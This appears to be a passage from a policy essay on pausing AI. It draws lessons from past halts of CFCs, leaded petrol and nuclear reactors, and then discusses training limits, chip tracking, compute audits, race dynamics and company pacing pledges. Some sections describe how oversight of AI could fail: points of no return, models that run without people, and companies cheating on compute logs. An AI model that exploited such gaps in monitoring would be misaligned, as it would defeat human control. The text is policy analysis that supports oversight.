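Many companies switched to substitutes called HFCs, which don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate, so in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those as well. C2ES's *The Montreal Protocol* estimates that this could avoid 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Some manufacturers have had to convert more than once. The treaty continued to work even though companies that had paid for one conversion had reason to resist the next. It may have worked because each conversion kept refrigerators running and gave chemical companies a new product to sell.

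### Leaded petrol

Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it made engines run more smoothly. By the 1970s, refineries and most cars were adapted to it. But The Automobile and American Life (2016) notes that motorists in the eastern and southern United States had been able to buy a substitute, Amoco's lead-free premium petrol, since 1915.

The harm from leaded fuel built up slowly, and no driver could see the damage done by one tank. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that the high lead levels in industrial countries came from human activity. A 1985 EPA study, cited by Type Investigations (2000), estimated that as many as 5,000 Americans a year died of lead-related heart disease before the phase-out.

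Efforts to control other pollutants did much to end the use of leaded petrol. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required cleaner exhaust, and General Motors agreed to fit catalytic converters, which use platinum to break down pollutants. Lead ruins the platinum, as The Nation explains. In 1973 the EPA therefore required refiners to produce unleaded petrol for the new cars, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline*. In November that year, the EPA also announced a gradual reduction of lead in all petrol.

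Each converter was a complementary investment in unleaded petrol, the substitute for leaded. It was worth more if leaded petrol disappeared, so m − s in the pause-cost formula was negative, and each additional converter lowered the cost of stopping. Waiting therefore made a ban easier. Suppose a country replaces a tenth of its cars each year and all new cars have converters. A ban on leaded petrol in the first year would affect the owners of at least nine-tenths of the cars. In the ninth year it would affect only the owners of the oldest tenth or so, because everyone else would already be buying unleaded.

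Carmakers adopted catalytic converters under pressure from the law, though critics in the industry called them impractical. Ethyl, which made the lead additive, sued the EPA and lost in court in 1976.

The reductions began that year, and the EPA tightened its limits sharply in 1985 and 1986. Some refineries could produce petrol without lead more easily than others. Newell and Rogers describe in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* how the government let refineries trade lead credits or save them for later. A refinery that used less lead than its limit allowed could sell the difference to one that needed more time to convert. This lowered the total cost without letting total lead use exceed the limits.

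The American phase-out of leaded petrol ended in January 1996, more than 22 years after the first rule, although small propeller planes still use leaded fuel. Average blood lead levels in the United States fell by more than 75%. Other countries took longer, and the last one stopped selling leaded petrol for cars only in 2021, according to The Truth About Cars' *The End of Leaded Gasoline, Lessons to Remember* (2021). The halt did not reverse all the harm. The European Environment Agency found that lead levels in soils and sediments remained high.

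### How the cases compare

| | Capital at stake | Who owned it | Substitute | Visibility of harm | Compensation | From decision to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Very little | Universities | Safer experiments | Hypothetical | None | Immediate |
| Zwentendorf | One finished plant, 8 billion schillings | Electricity companies | Existing power supply, later a coal plant | No accident in Austria | Owners won a first ruling, but the state appealed | Immediate, as it never opened |
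| Japan's reactors | 54 reactors | Regional electricity companies | Old fossil-fuel plants and imported fuel | Very high after Fukushima | Customers paid through higher prices | 14 months |
| CFCs | Chemical plants, factories and appliances | Chemical companies, manufacturers and households | New chemicals, some of them later restricted | Low until the ozone hole | $3.73 billion for poorer countries | 6 years in rich countries, 20 in poorer ones |
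| Leaded petrol (US) | Additive plants, refineries and older cars | Ethyl, refiners and drivers | Unleaded petrol, on sale since 1915 | Low, but measurable in blood | Tradable credits eased the cost for refiners | 22 years |

(For CFCs, the last column counts from the 1990 agreement to end their use completely.)

In all four cases where capital was already in place, societies stopped one way of providing a service, but people kept the service itself. Austrians and Japanese still had electricity, refrigerators still worked, and motorists still drove. A pause in AI deployment would work like this only where there was still another way to provide the service.

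The amount already spent is a poor guide to how quickly a technology was stopped. Zwentendorf never started and Japan's reactors stopped within 14 months, although both were expensive and had few other uses. Leaded petrol took more than two decades to phase out, even though a substitute existed before the problem did. This is partly because a few electricity companies owned the reactors and a regulator could check each one, while lead was in millions of fuel tanks. The slow phase-out also gave refineries and owners of older cars time to adapt, whereas Japan paid heavily for stopping quickly.

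A halt did not require a visible disaster either. Only Japan's followed one. The Austrians voted more than seven years before Chernobyl, and governments agreed to cut CFCs mainly because of scientists' measurements and predictions.

Stopping a technology also seems easier when powerful companies can profit from the change or pass on its cost. Chemical companies could sell replacements for CFCs, and carmakers that fitted catalytic converters needed unleaded petrol. Japan's electricity companies could recover some of their costs from customers. A general AI pause would offer fewer such opportunities. Staffing agencies and call-centre operators would gain business, but they have much less political influence than the companies that would lose business.

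### Why these cases may be too encouraging

CFCs and the lead in petrol were ingredients with a limited number of uses, so engineers could look for another coolant or another way to make petrol burn smoothly. Other power stations could also replace the reactors' electricity, using the same wires. But companies use AI to answer calls, write software and examine medical images, and each use needs a different fallback. A government planning a deployment pause would have to find out which of thousands of AI uses had a workable replacement.

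Most of these halts, like the conversion of the chlorine plants, were meant to be permanent, which gave companies more reason to invest in alternatives than a temporary pause would. The cases are therefore better evidence about phasing AI out of a particular use than about switching it off for a year. Japan's halt is the closest to a deployment pause, and it cost the public the most.

The famous cases are a biased sample of attempts to restrain technology. People remember the Montreal Protocol because it worked, and failed attempts leave fewer traces. Suppose that 20 out of 100 attempts succeed, and that historians write about 90% of the successes but only 10% of the failures. A reader would find 18 successes and 8 failures, and might conclude that restraint usually works. Restraint often comes late or only in part, as with fossil fuels and the chlorine industry's use of asbestos.

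Early attempts to stop leaded petrol failed. In the 1920s, public health experts called for a permanent national ban, and some American cities and states banned it for a time, but the fuel spread for another half-century. According to Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history*, the early debate had been so thoroughly forgotten by 1974 that none of the lawyers in the court battle over lead knew about it.

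## What would keep a later pause possible?

A government that sees no need to pause AI today may still want to be able to pause it in ten years. How it should prepare depends on what could take that ability away, and sunk investment is only one possible cause.

### What could take the option away

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have proposed an international halt to the most advanced AI. The paper sorts the developments into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

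| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of AI chips | | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | Chip monitoring becomes unreliable |
| Limits on training | Better algorithms; new ways of building AI | Training across many sites; failed limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops one, releases one, or releases one that can run without people | | |
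| Politics | | Society depends on AI or wants more of it; geopolitical changes | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Dependence on AI gets the middle rating. Spending on data centres isn't rated separately. Barnett mentions it only briefly, under dependence, as investment that assumes AI will keep improving. Company influence, which Callander feared would outgrow the regulators, counts as reversible.

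The five developments in the "almost impossible" column all involve knowledge or software, which don't wear out. In the pause-cost model, K shrinks once companies stop investing, but people don't forget a better algorithm. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today, it would take about 41 after five years at the slowest rate, or about three after two years at the fastest. A limit on training would therefore have to cover ever smaller groups of chips.

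These ratings are Barnett's judgement, not measurements. Barnett accepts that nobody knows where the points of no return lie, and concludes that governments should act early. But the same ignorance would justify acting early at any date, and it gives no basis for deciding how much to spend. Barnett partly avoids this problem by recommending fairly cheap steps that fall short of a halt. Governments would track chips, keep chip production concentrated, fund research on monitoring, require companies to report what their models can do, and talk to China.

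Barnett wants small users to rent computing from a few large data centres instead of buying chips, so that inspectors could find the chips more easily. This step conflicts with Collingridge's advice to prefer many small units.

### Halting training while people keep using AI

Barnett's plan would ban the training of models above a certain size and leave existing ones in use. It builds on the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so people could keep using it, but nobody could train another like it.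 Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades.

Such a halt would spare most of what AI's users have built and strand much of what its developers have built:

| Investment | Effect of a long halt to training |
|---|---|
| The insurer's links and procedures | Keep their value |
| Chips and buildings that serve customers | Keep running |
| Training clusters | Can serve customers instead, probably for less money |
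| Data centres built for the demand that better models would bring | Lose much of their expected revenue |
| Procedures designed for a model that doesn't exist yet | Stay idle |
| Research teams and unfinished models | Lose most of their value |

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a developer could slow its research on better models by moving chips to other work. In the paper's example, research drops from 66% of a company's computing to 20%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. This gives the company about 2.7 times as much computing to sell. If it had to cut its prices by more than 63% to sell it all, it would earn less from customers than before. Lower prices would also attract more users, making a later deployment pause more expensive.

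The amount of investment stranded by a training halt also depends on how governments define the forbidden work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. They still try to exempt safety research and narrow product development, though they acknowledge that the rule would be easier to apply without those exemptions. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log what their chips do, publish a summary about every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check it. They think extra checks could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

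The plan works only while the models already in use are safe enough to keep. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. No one has a reliable way to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would therefore have to monitor use as well as training. If they didn't trust the monitoring, they might have to switch chips off.

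A government that waits too long could therefore need to pause deployment when pausing training would once have been enough. By then, more companies would probably have closed their call centres. Sunk investment would make the deployment pause more expensive, though it would not be the reason the government needed one.

### When does a pause at home need one abroad?

If an AI claims system treats policyholders unfairly, a regulator can stop it at home whatever other countries do. Domestic companies may lose some business to foreign competitors, but the policyholders are still better off. A halt to superintelligence is different because a system built anywhere could endanger everyone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

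Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that whether states keep racing depends on how much they fear losing control of the technology. Many critics conclude that every country will keep racing. Roussel and colleagues accept that this can happen, and they quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

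In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control and both states suffer. A state should pause, provided its rival does too, if:

C ≥ W × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q / r − 1

C is the cost of losing control, measured as a multiple of the value of winning safely. W is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing. The added risk r is 0.15, q is the rival's chance of winning if both pause, and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A second formula gives the higher value of C at which a state should pause even if its rival races. For two evenly matched states, the formulas give:

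| Case | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| The loser keeps 30% of the value (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

In the first case, both states race if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each wants to do what the other does, so a pause depends on trust and inspections. Above 8.9, both pause even without an agreement.

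If one state is well ahead, the one behind becomes the obstacle to a pause. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused, and the other figures are the same as in the first case. The leader would pause whatever its rival did once C passed 1.4, but the rival would keep racing until C reached 3.6.

The model leaves out the domestic costs of a pause, such as stranded data centres and lost output. If these come to 0.1 for a state, a tenth of the value of winning safely, the first threshold in the table rises from 1.6 to 2.4. Countries that have built heavily in expectation of better models would therefore need to be considerably more afraid before agreeing to pause.

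The model also overstates the safety of pausing, because it assumes that even when both states pause, one eventually wins and never loses control. A pause in the model is therefore closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a ban. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, including that each state makes one choice and acts as a single decision-maker. Two of the seven authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Their evidence that fear of AI is growing comes largely from American polls and Western governments, so it is weak evidence about China.

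Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. AI diplomacy is nowhere near that stage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, mentions White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He wants to combine such cooperation with continued limits on chip exports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises much of Anthropic's strategy but agrees that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions.

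### Making it cheaper to switch AI off

Governments and companies can also prepare for the more expensive kind of pause, in which AI already in use has to stop. The most direct way is to keep a fallback. The hypothetical insurer could retain 60 of its 600 agents for $3 million a year. If its AI had to stop, the call centre would be back to full strength in about ten months at the training rate assumed earlier.

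Suppose keeping the agents saved the insurer $9 million in a year-long pause and saved its customers $51 million by settling claims that would otherwise go unpaid. The insurer would keep them voluntarily only if it thought a pause was at least 33% likely in any given year. Once the customers' savings are counted, a 5% chance would be enough to justify keeping them. This gap is a reason for governments to require or fund fallbacks in essential services such as hospitals and payment systems. If a requirement covered only some companies in a market, their competitors could undercut them.

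A fallback that nobody has tested may not work. The test has to exclude every AI model, not just the usual supplier's. Realistic tests carry some risk. If doctors find fewer growths when they stop using AI, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests, a hospital's test could harm patients unless it added extra checks.

#### Systems that allow a change of model

The Pentagon's slow departure from Anthropic shows why a buyer might want contracts and software that make it easy to change models. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, calculates what this flexibility is worth to a company that can deploy AI fully now, run a pilot, or wait. A pilot earns nothing at first but teaches the company to use AI better later. Full deployment earns money at once, but its cost is sunk, and the installed system captures only a share ρ of later improvements in AI. In the numerical example, the value of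 deploying now is:

k × m − I + δ × (k + d) × [m + ρ × (M − m)]

Here k is the company's skill at using AI (0.8), m is the quality of today's AI (1), and M is the quality expected in the next period. Deployment costs I (2) and raises the company's skill by d (0.2). The discount factor on later earnings is δ (0.95).

If M is 1.8, deploying a modular system with ρ at 0.8 is worth 0.36, and deploying a rigid one with ρ at 0.2 is worth −0.10. A pilot is worth 0.12, so the company should deploy the modular system but run only a pilot if its system would be rigid. Deployment and the pilot are worth the same when ρ is about 0.48. If M is 2.4, a pilot is worth much more and the break-even ρ rises to 0.73, so faster progress can be a reason to commit later.

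But modularity can also lead a company to deploy AI fully when it would otherwise have run a pilot. That would put more AI into use, which could make a general pause harder unless people can take over the models' work.

The buyer pays for the extra engineering, a cost Tewari's model omits, and suppliers lose some of their hold over customers. Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI, and describes the numbers as illustrations rather than estimates.

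#### Phased deadlines

Advance notice gives companies time to rebuild, as it did for refineries that had to remove lead from petrol. Staggered deadlines also keep companies from all recruiting staff at once. In the meantime, though, people remain exposed to any harm the technology causes.

Suppose a sudden halt costs the insurer $35 million and nine months' notice reduces this to $26 million. If its AI system does $500,000 of harm a month, the notice period allows $4.5 million of harm to save $9 million. At $2 million of harm a month, it allows $18 million of harm for the same saving. Long deadlines therefore work well for harms that build up slowly but poorly for emergencies. Companies may also spend the notice period lobbying for an extension instead of preparing.

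#### Compensation agreed in advance

Owners who expect compensation have less reason to fight a pause, but also less reason to build cautiously. The company in the earlier example expected a $2.5 million profit over five years from its $25 million system, unless a pause removed a year's savings of $5.5 million. If taxpayers promised to replace those savings, the company would build even knowing that a pause was coming.

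An insurance fund paid for by the industry could avoid this. With a 10% chance of a pause each year, a fair premium would be $550,000 a year, or $2.75 million over the system's life. That is more than the expected profit, so the company would not build. But somebody has to estimate the chance of a pause, and the industry would lobby for a low estimate. Premiums that were too low would subsidise overbuilding, and taxpayers might have to cover the fund's shortfall.

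Governments could instead promise fixed compensation based on what existed before a certain date, so that later building would not increase it. This would remove the incentive to overbuild, but owners of newer systems would still have a strong reason to resist a pause.

#### Conditions announced before companies invest

A government can also say in advance what would lead it to order a pause. Tewari's model has no pause, but we can easily add one that might prevent all use of AI in the second period. If the company learns whether there will be a pause before it decides whether to follow up its pilot, the pilot becomes a better choice than the modular system above (with M at 1.8) when the probability of a pause is more than about 18%. A credible condition could thus steer companies towards trials that they can abandon cheaply.

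This would require companies to give up some profitable projects, and their customers would get some services later. Outsiders also have to be able to observe the condition. A rule that ordered a pause after a certain number of serious failures in hospitals would be clear, but it would give hospitals and suppliers a reason not to report them. With an adaptive speed limit, regulators don't have to choose a single trigger years ahead.

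### What have AI companies and governments promised?

In late 2026, AI companies began to talk publicly about "pacing", by which they mostly mean developing more capable models more slowly. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that governments seek agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

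The second essay, on 30 November, went further, announcing that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help build better ones. Amodei still called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. The promise does not specify any measurement or event that would lead the company to that conclusion.

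Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, interpreted the shorter period as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic had gone public that month. If so, money already invested in AI is limiting restraint even at a company that argues for it. The delay in training is more substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei points out in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

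OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a stated milestone. The main measure would be perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of a text. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Pachocki expects major new abilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. Davidmanheim objects that a simple comparison of scores would mislead because Anthropic's models divide text into smaller pieces than OpenAI's.

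Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own scores. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that, by Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same perplexity but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on perplexity alone would have treated them the same. Kaplan also warned that such a limit could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

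OpenAI's leaders have said that it paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, The Rupture Brief reports, but their statement named no outside body that had verified the pause. Outside checks also have limits. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but a government would need fuller access before relying on such findings to order or lift a pause. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

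Governments have promised less. Anthropic CEO Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence encourages companies to admit outside evaluators. But AI legislation in Congress has largely stalled. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this may change when Democrats take control in January. Amodei wants any new law to limit how fast AI can improve itself.

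These proposals concern how fast companies develop AI. Some companies' safety frameworks also cover deployment. They name abilities that would make a model too dangerous without adequate safeguards, such as helping people with little training to make biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum describes how companies use test results in decisions about developing or deploying a model. A company could hold back a new model under such a framework. But an insurer deciding whether to close its call centre would need to know what could trigger a general halt to AI already in use, and no company or government seems to have named such a trigger.
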